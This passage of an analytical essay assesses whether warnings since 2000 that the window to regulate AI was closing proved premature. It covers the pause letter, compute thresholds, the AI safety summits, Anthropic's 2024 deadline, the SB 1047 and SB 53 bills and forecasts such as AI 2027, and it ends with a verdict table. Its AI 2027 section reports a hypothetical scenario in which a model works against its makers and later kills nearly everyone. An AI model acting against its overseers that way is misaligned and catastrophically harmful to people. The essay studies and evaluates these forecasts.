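A week after her speech, the pause letter turned six months old, and the Future of Life Institute gathered comments from well-known signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Rachel Bronson, head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said representatives "must act before it is too late". Russell was pleased that governments had finally started paying attention and added, "Let's hope it's not too late." He had earlier compared AI to aliens due to arrive in thirty years. Harari now compared it to a fleet of alien spaceships due in "a few years", and said that without action we might lose control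 of our planet within that time.

Bronson's and Russell's remarks are too vague to score. Harari's comes closer to a deadline, but "a few years" could mean three or six, and he said only that we might lose control. As of the end of 2026, we haven't lost control. It would be harsh to call him wrong yet, but odd to keep his claim open into the 2030s.

### Nobody paused

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, though this had little to do with the letter. The next month, Google announced at its developers' conference that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, about two weeks before he signed the letter, and xAI released its first chatbot that November.

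No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 both came out in July and were weaker. But the letter had asked for a pause in training, not in releases, and companies kept training. Over the next six months, OpenAI released a cheaper and improved GPT-4, Google released Gemini Ultra, and in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat the original GPT-4 on most of the usual tests.

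Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were stuck in a "race to the bottom". He still considered it a success, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, because it had made it respectable to talk about the danger. That was probably true, though campaigners tend to claim successes like this when their demands aren't met. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had also signed, told the institute there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and that no new laws had passed.

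A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's director, Aguirre (2024), listed developments from that year: an executive order by President Biden, an international declaration and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. He also wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that lawmakers must act "before it is too late".

The companies turned down the request for a pause, but that doesn't show whether it was good advice. A six-month pause might have led to useful rules, or the companies might have spent the time buying chips and then trained bigger models than they otherwise would have. The institute's favourite precedent was the biologists' pause in the 1970s on moving DNA between organisms, but those biologists worked mainly in universities and didn't have investors waiting for a product.

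The claim that a pause was urgent is undecided, since "now" specifies when to start but not when it becomes too late. On a stricter reading, the institute meant that a pause had to start before the next generation of models. That claim was premature, because companies have trained several generations since then and governments could still order a six-month pause. A pause would be harder to arrange now, though. In 2023 the institute wrote that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". There are now more of them, in more countries and with far more money at stake, although some of the companies' leaders returned to the idea of slowing down in 2026.

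By the summer of 2024, anyone could download a model about as good as GPT-4, so governments could no longer stop the technology at that level. After that, people who wanted a pause had to ask for one at a higher level of capability. If the signatories had said in 2023 that the chance to stop at GPT-4 would last about a year, they would have been right.

### Rules for models above 10^23 operations

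In 2023, some campaigners and think tanks wanted strict rules for models that now look harmless. Sceptics treat those proposals as failed predictions and often cite them as further evidence that people raised false alarms that year.

The rules usually depended on how much arithmetic goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind a computer stores with a decimal point. For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

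training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve the weight.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so GPT-3 required about 3 × 10^23 operations. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which required about 8 × 10^23. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimated it at about 2 × 10^25. Epoch also estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that could only play Go, required more than 10^23.

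In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed heavy duties for developers of general-purpose models that took between 10^23 and 10^26 operations to train. That range included GPT-3, which had been on sale for three years without causing much harm. Developers would need outside audits and strong security, and would have to promise to stop developing or withdraw any model they couldn't show was absolutely trustworthy.

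It also covered Llama 2, which Meta had made available for download before the proposal came out, so that model could no longer be withdrawn.

Even so, people can propose a low threshold while expecting nearly all the models above it to be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit costs $1 million and would prevent an accident costing $10 billion. The audit is worth paying for if the chance of the accident is more than 1 in 10,000, so pointing to a harmless model doesn't refute the case for audits. PauseAI, a campaign group that wanted to ban models more powerful than GPT-4, said it didn't think current models were an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably wouldn't be either.

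Another reason to start with a low limit was that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, took about 200 times 10^23 operations. At the slow rate, a company could train an equally good model with 10^23 operations in 2027, not quite five years later. At the fast rate, it could have done so by the end of 2023. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the limit year by year for this reason.

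But a threshold can be a mistake even if it isn't a failed prediction. About 100 of the chips companies were using in 2023 could do 10^23 operations in a month, at a cost of roughly $140,000 ($2 per chip per hour). By April 2024 Epoch had counted 81 models above that threshold. A regulator with a small staff would have spent most of its time on models that were already out of date, and the campaigners would have lost some credibility as a result.

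Critics have said that the protest group StopAI once warned of sudden extinction from any model above 10^23 operations and demanded that companies delete all such models, but this accusation is harder to check. If it is true, a fringe group raised the kind of false alarm that sceptics describe.

Governments mostly chose thresholds higher than 10^23 operations. Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Biden's order did use 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, and in 2025 the European Commission picked it as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. For most developers that classification means paperwork, so 10^23 is a much more sensible threshold for it than for deciding which models to withdraw.

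### Bletchley Park and the summits after it

Sunak invited governments and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A week before it opened, Bengio, Hinton and other researchers published a paper, which TNW covered under the headline *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023).

Sunak's own message was calmer. Two days later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and then said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and he chose to wait. But he also announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models to find out what they could do. Funding this kind of research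 makes sense if the reason for waiting is that too little is known.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They called it "a unique moment to act", a phrase that covers the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. They used "especially urgent" only for understanding the risks better and working out what to do about them. They promised to meet again in 2024 but set no deadline for any rule.

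Bengio went further in an interview reported in DW's *AI* (2023). He said that "maybe already the next generation" of models, due in 2024, could be very dangerous, and that governments needed to start preparing, which a few did. The models of 2024 turned out not to be very dangerous, so his worry was premature by at least a year, though he had raised it only as a possibility.

DW also reported that delegates discussed, behind closed doors, a pause on the next generation of models. They didn't agree to one. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a polite disagreement over what the problem was, between people who feared extinction, people who mainly saw opportunities, and people concerned with national security. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), a group of civil rights campaigners urged governments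 to regulate the harms people already suffered instead of looking only at the newest models.

The summit had some practical results. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* mentions a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to set up an expert panel. Bengio chaired the panel, whose work became the *International AI Safety Report*. The United States announced its own safety institute, and by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The testing was voluntary, and neither institute could stop a company from selling a model that did badly.

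The second summit was in Seoul in May 2024. The day before it began, the researchers who had warned of losing control published a revised version of their paper in *Science*. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Russell called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". The summit produced a voluntary code instead. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

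In effect, these companies agreed to pause, but at a point each would choose for itself. About a dozen had published a policy by the next summit or soon after. Some policies are much more definite than others, and a company can rewrite its own.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts had replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action", and much of the talk was about investment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* said that the summit "pivoted to boosterism" just as company heads were warning that AGI might be in sight. Amodei was also among its critics. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, which was milder about the dangers than Bletchley's.

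That month Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models. The Delhi summit of February 2026 had "Impact" in its title, and the Indian hosts focused on what AI could do for poorer countries.

The officials at Bletchley called it a unique moment to act but didn't say how long it would last, so whether they were right is undecided. But the chance to get the United States, China and Britain to sign the same statement about catastrophic risk was gone within fifteen months, because the US government changed and attitudes shifted nearly everywhere else. Nobody who warned in 2023 that time was running out had named these changes as the danger.

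## 2024 and 2025: deadlines with dates attached

On 31 October 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months and warned that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". Nobody at Bletchley Park a year earlier had told governments how long they had. Anthropic's eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026, so most parts of this warning can be checked.

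Anthropic wanted laws that would make the developers of the most capable models publish their safety policies and the results of their tests on each new generation of models. It also wanted someone to verify what the companies published, and some incentive for them not to write weak policies. It preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it suggested state laws as a backstop.

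Anthropic's claim was only about "proactive" laws, and the chance to pass those would end when models became dangerous. Governments could still pass AI laws after that, but Anthropic warned that delay might lead to hasty, badly designed rules that held back progress and still failed to prevent the harm.

### Two to three years from July 2023

Anthropic reminded readers that about a year earlier it had warned of real risks within two to three years, from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The warning dates from July 2023, when Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could already supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably. He said there was a "substantial risk" that in two to three years (July 2025 to July 2026) it could supply all of them unless safeguards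 were in place. The next day, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gave the same time frame, after biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its model.

Amodei called this a straightforward extrapolation. He told the senators that an AI system's power can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the training method. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Power would therefore grow by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 2, or nearly 6, each year at the slow end, and 5 × 2 × 2, or 20, at the fast end. Two years at the slow rate gives about 32 times the power of 2023, and three years at the fast rate gives 8,000 times. The range is enormous,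 and the calculation doesn't show how much power a model needs before it can help somebody make a weapon, so the two to three years were an expert guess.

By October 2024 Anthropic had better evidence. In a year, the best score on SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, had risen from 2% to 49%. On the hardest part of a science test called GPQA, the best score had risen from 39% to 77%, close to the 81% that human experts score. But the company admitted that models still gave someone trying to build a weapon fairly little help beyond what ordinary software and the internet offered.

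### What legislators had passed by the end of April 2026

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, sets up a way to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek fines. The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) that the law was especially important because the federal government had failed to produce a sensible policy.

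New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the whole text with California's, almost word for word, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislators negotiated to restore a few stricter provisions. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, eight months after Anthropic's deadline.

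The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU had adopted these rules before Anthropic published its warning, so they were not a response to it. The EU could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026.

Congress passed nothing comparable. President Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

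California did most of what Anthropic had asked for on disclosure, seven months before its deadline. SB 53 covers every major AI company in the state where most of them are based, so it works almost like a national rule. But the law does little to check whether what the companies publish is true, and a company can still write itself an undemanding policy and comply with it.

### A dangerous model with 23 days left

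On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, that allowed an attacker to remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen large organisations and more than 40 smaller or more specialised ones so that they could fix their software before anyone else had a model as good.

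Companies exaggerate what their products can do, so an outside test mattered here. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated company network it had built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

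The network had no one defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target. The model also got stuck in a second simulation, of industrial equipment. About a month later, in May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had beaten the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6.

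The 2023 forecast was therefore right about cyberattacks. Anthropic's deadline also held up on this point, since the danger arrived three weeks before the eighteen months ran out and Congress had not acted. The chance to pass a federal law before AI could break into computer networks on its own is gone. The danger would probably have arrived in 2026 even if Anthropic had not built the model that fulfilled its own forecast, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close enough behind for the institute to compare the two.

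### What is known about biological weapons

The evidence on biology is much less clear, and the best experiment found almost no difference between people with and without AI. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks resembling those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use the best AI models, without the usual safety filters, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the main sequence of tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without it.

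Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. People with AI did tend to get further before they failed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices using AI were about four times as accurate as novices using only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. One explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory results is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't teach.

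Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, have since shown that this can't be the whole explanation. They went through the chat logs and lab notebooks from the 2025 trial. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA, and the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as choosing correctly. Only 29 of them used the right pieces and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, which doesn't suggest an insurmountable barrier for beginners. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

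Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to invent a new one. The same month, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development. Outside testers were a little more restrained. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported in October that the models the British institute tested had got better at biology questions but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small loop of DNA. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest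 model was highly capable in biology, but not a clear jump over earlier ones.

So the biological half of the 2023 forecast is probably about right, perhaps a few months early, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Amodei's forecast also applied only if nobody added safeguards, and companies have added them, though they don't always keep them on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with Claude without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, a total of 133 million exchanges.

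### After the deadline

The US government became much more active on AI after April, which suggests that the chance to regulate it did not close at the end of that month. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

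On 9 June Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public model in the same class as Mythos Preview, and a version with fewer restrictions for a small group of cyberdefenders. Three days later the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods away from foreign rivals. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

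The warning was premature as a general claim that governments had to act by April 2026 or not at all, because six weeks after that deadline a government could still take the most advanced models in the world off the market. But Anthropic's other prediction, about hasty rules, looks fairly accurate. Officials improvised these controls under laws written for other purposes, and in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, so a company planning its next model has to guess what will be acceptable.

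Congress was also more willing to act after the deadline than before it. In early June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. Hardly anyone in Congress would have supported such a blocking power in 2024. None of these proposals has become law, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

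### Amodei's account of the delay

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that governments' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He argued that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks, citing Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. When the company wrote a fixed list of requirements for future models, he says, items that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A legislature can't easily rewrite a statute in a few weeks, as a company can with its own policy.

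Laws written in 2024 could have come too early and those of June 2026 at least a year late, but only if the right moment was in the first half of 2025. Anthropic spent 2025 campaigning for disclosure rules and didn't ask for a power to block models until June 2026, which by Amodei's own standard was also about a year late.

Amodei also tells the history more neatly than it happened. In July 2023 he asked the Senate to consider making every new model pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, comparing AI to cars and airplanes, and accepted that this might slow development substantially. He makes the same comparison in 2026. In between, Anthropic asked for less, perhaps because it had learned how poor the tests were or because it saw no chance of getting more. The essay gives both reasons.

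Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. The proposal would require outside testing and let a government agency stop a company from releasing more models until the company had fixed a violation. In 2024 Anthropic said that a federal law could replace state laws. It now says that Congress should leave state laws in place unless it passes a law at least as rigorous as this proposal.

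Amodei ended the essay by describing "a unique window of opportunity", because frightening evidence and public anger had made politicians unusually open to acting. Anthropic had said in 2024 that the window was closing, and in 2026 it was saying that one had opened. The two claims don't really conflict, since the first window depended on what models could do and the second on what politicians would listen to. But the danger that closed the first window also made politicians more willing to act, and anyone setting a deadline for a law should remember that this happens often.

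### Whether Anthropic gains from the rules it wants

In October 2025 the investor David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit a company and hurt its competitors. Anthropic had published a safety policy in September 2023, and in 2024 it proposed a law requiring everyone to have one, which would have placed little burden on Anthropic itself. Warning that models are about to become dangerous also helps to advertise them.

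The charge is weaker than it sounds, because the rules exempt the small companies Sacks said he was worried about. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 2026 proposal has a similar threshold and would cover only about five companies, including Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The article also notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court when it published the proposal, so it had plenty of reasons to want to look responsible. But a company that only wanted an advantage wouldn't normally ask for a power the government could use against its own best product.

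Some safety campaigners make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic asked for too little and built the dangerous model anyway. The record partly supports them. Anthropic's 2024 warning was accurate about cyberattacks, and the laws it backed in response let a government read about a dangerous model but not stop it.

### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

A 2024 California bill provides a test of Amodei's argument that an early law would have missed the real risks. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February of that year. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors from 2026, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have sued companies that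 broke these rules.

The bill's supporters thought the matter was urgent, though they gave no dates. In August the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", and named biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

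Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based only on their size, not on how people used them, and said this could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Other opponents included OpenAI, which wanted federal rules, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, who feared the bill would harm universities and developers who share their models freely. Newsom then asked Li and others to write the report that led to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto.

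The employees' claim is undecided because "soon" isn't a deadline, but their forecast about cyberattacks came true within two years. The text of SB 1047 doesn't fit Amodei's argument very well. It listed cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and crimes that an AI commits with little human oversight, which are close to three of the four dangers in Anthropic's 2026 proposal. Legislators could see where the trouble would come from, but they couldn't have written a good test for it in 2024, so they left the details to the companies and their auditors.

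California can still pass the stronger law at any time, despite the veto. But under the vetoed bill, auditors would have started work in January 2026, three months before Mythos Preview, and a later law can't give the state those three months.

### "Situational Awareness" and the secrets of the laboratories

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment there, in April 2024. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reached this view by extending trends. Each year, companies were using about three times as much computing power to train their best models, and better algorithms gave roughly another threefold gain, for a combined gain of about tenfold. After adding the gains from turning chatbots into agents that could use a computer, he concluded that the four years after GPT-4 could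 bring another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI companies were so poorly secured against spying that "in the next 12-24 months, we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party. He said this failure would be irreversible. He wanted the laboratories locked down before then, a deadline that fell between June 2025 and June 2026.

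Chinese companies did get hold of the main breakthrough of that period, but perhaps not by theft. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could solve harder problems if it learned to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did the same, and published its method. The best Chinese models are now some months behind the best American ones. We would see much the same thing whether spies had stolen a great deal or nothing, so Aschenbrenner's claim is undecided and may stay that way. If he was right, those secrets can't be made secret again, but the companies have new ones every few months that better security would still help protect.

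Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up well so far. He expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and it has. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which hasn't happened yet. He later started an investment fund based on the same view of the future. He has therefore gained from people believing him, but he has also put money behind what he wrote.

### Amodei after Paris

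When the Paris summit ended in February 2025 with very little said about AI's dangers, Amodei called it a "missed opportunity". "Time is short," he wrote on 11 February, arguing that governments had to move faster to keep up with the technology. He expected AI to have capabilities like those of a country of geniuses in a datacenter, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. He wanted the next summit to prioritize democracies' lead in AI, security risks, and disruption to jobs.

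The next summit, in Delhi, did not do this. Governments could still hold a better one, and Amodei didn't say when it would be too late, so his claim that time was running out is undecided. The forecast's deadline is 2030. It would be easy to defend without the words "almost certainly", since "possibly by 2026" allows for nearly anything.

### The scenario called "AI 2027"

On 3 April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about how AI might develop. They wrote that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would be "enormous, exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". In the story, an American company uses AI agents to do its AI research. Each generation of agents speeds up work on the next, and by the end of 2027 the company has a superintelligence.

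AI 2027 puts the deadline in October 2027, when researchers find evidence that their latest model is working against them and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee slows down and people survive. In the other it carries on because China is close behind, and the AI kills nearly everyone a few years later. If this is a window claim, it is that people must be ready to stop by the autumn of 2027, and it is undecided because that date is still ahead. Its authors also said that 2027 was not a firm prediction, and some of them expected AI to take longer even at the time.

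In February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland compared the predictions for 2025 in AI 2027, the scenario they had co-written, with what had happened. Almost no one else who has issued such a warning has gone back to check it. On the things they could measure, they estimated that AI had moved at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on a version of the SWE-bench programming test by the middle of 2025, and no public model had reached it by the end of the year. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

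The authors were grading their own forecasts and may have been generous, but the forecasts were specific and public, so anyone who thought 65% was too high could recalculate it. At 65% of the forecast pace, the 33 months from the story's publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029. Even with that delay of a year and a half, there would be very little time to prepare. The slower pace didn't last, in the authors' opinion, and in November 2026 they sharply shortened their forecasts.

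### Two appeals from the autumn of 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, along with well over 100,000 others. The demand was simpler than that of the 2023 pause letter, which had a six-month period that could be misread, and it set no deadline. No government has imposed the ban, but the claim is undecided because nobody has built a superintelligence and governments could still act.

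A month earlier, on 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted governments to agree on things that no AI should ever do, or that nobody should ever do with AI, and to have the agreement working, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They wrote that governments had to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes", because experts expected human control over AI to become harder in the coming years.

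As of 5 December 2026 there is no such agreement, and the deadline is 26 days away. The presidents of the United States and China addressed one of the most obvious lines in November 2024, when they said that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but nothing enforces that statement.

Governments were never likely to agree on red lines within fifteen months. Diplomats in Geneva took more than twelve years just to agree to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, which are a single kind of machine. The organisers may have chosen the date to get governments moving, but they also said the window for action would close, so the date should be judged like the other deadlines. Unless something drastic happens in the next few weeks, governments will be able to negotiate the same red lines in January on much the same terms, and the call will have been premature.

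## How many of the claims proved premature

Most of the warnings from 2000 to 2025 fit into one table. It includes a claim only if a named person or organisation made it, it urges people to do something, and it states or clearly implies that the chance to do so will end. Forecasts without advice are excluded, so both sides lose some evidence. The table omits the Singularity Institute's failed guess about when its own AI would surpass humans, and the 80 researchers who correctly told Etzioni in 2016 that superintelligence wasn't coming within ten years.

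A warning that the same person repeated gets one row, and a warning with two different verdicts gets two. Warnings about nanotechnology count because fear of it drove the first plans for AI. Claims made in 2026 are too recent to include.

| Year | Claimant | Action urged | Deadline | Closing mechanism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky | Build a superintelligence | 2010 | Nanotech weapons | Premature |
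| 2000 | Joy | Give up research on assemblers | About 2020 (implied) | Machines that copy themselves | Premature |
| 2000 | Joy | Give up research on intelligent robots | 2030 (implied) | Machines that copy themselves | Undecided |
| 2005 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Study nanofactories and agree on limits | 2020 at the latest | The first nanofactory | Premature |
| 2008, 2017 | Yudkowsky | Start alignment research without waiting for a sign | None | Sudden arrival of AGI | Undecided |
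| 2014, 2017 | Musk | Start government oversight | 2019, or 2024 at the latest | Dangerous general AI | Premature |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them | About 2025 (implied) | Armies start using them | Borne out |
| 2017 | Heads of robotics and AI companies | Agree on any binding rules for these weapons | "We do not have long" | The weapons spread | Premature |
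| 2019 | OpenAI | Hold back GPT-2 and study misuse | Before release | Copies that nobody can recall | Answered |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | Solve alignment | Already past | Superintelligence comes first | Undecided |
| 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | Pause training beyond GPT-4 | "Now" | Race between companies | Undecided |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky | Shut down large training runs worldwide | None | Superhuman AI | Undecided |
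| 2023 | Harari, Harris and Raskin | Deal with AI before society depends on it | None | Dependence on AI | Undecided |
| 2023 | Von der Leyen | Pass the AI Act, set up a scientific panel, agree on global standards | None | Fast progress in AI | Undecided |
| 2023 | Governments at Bletchley Park | Understand the risks and respond | None | Not stated | Undecided |
| 2023 | Bengio | Prepare for dangerous models | 2024 | The next generation of models | Premature |
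| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Secure the laboratories | June 2026 at the latest | Chinese spying | Undecided |
| 2024 | Employees of AI companies | Sign SB 1047 | "Soon" | Dangerous models | Undecided |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Pass a federal law before AI can break into networks | 30 April 2026 | Dangerous models | Borne out |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Pass any law on frontier models | 30 April 2026 | Dangerous models | Premature |
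| 2025 | Amodei | Speed up government action | "Time is short" | A country of geniuses in a datacenter | Undecided |
| 2025 | California's expert report | Govern frontier AI | None | Not stated | Undecided |
| 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Be ready to stop | Autumn 2027 | AI working against its makers | Undecided |
| 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Agree on enforceable red lines | End of 2026 | Loss of human control | Undecided |
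| 2025 | Signatories of the superintelligence statement | Ban superintelligence | None | Arrival of superintelligence | Undecided |

Events have tested only nine of the 25 entries, of which seven proved premature and two were borne out. Of the other 16, one was answered and 15 are undecided. Eleven of the undecided entries never had a usable date, so the passage of time alone will never settle them.

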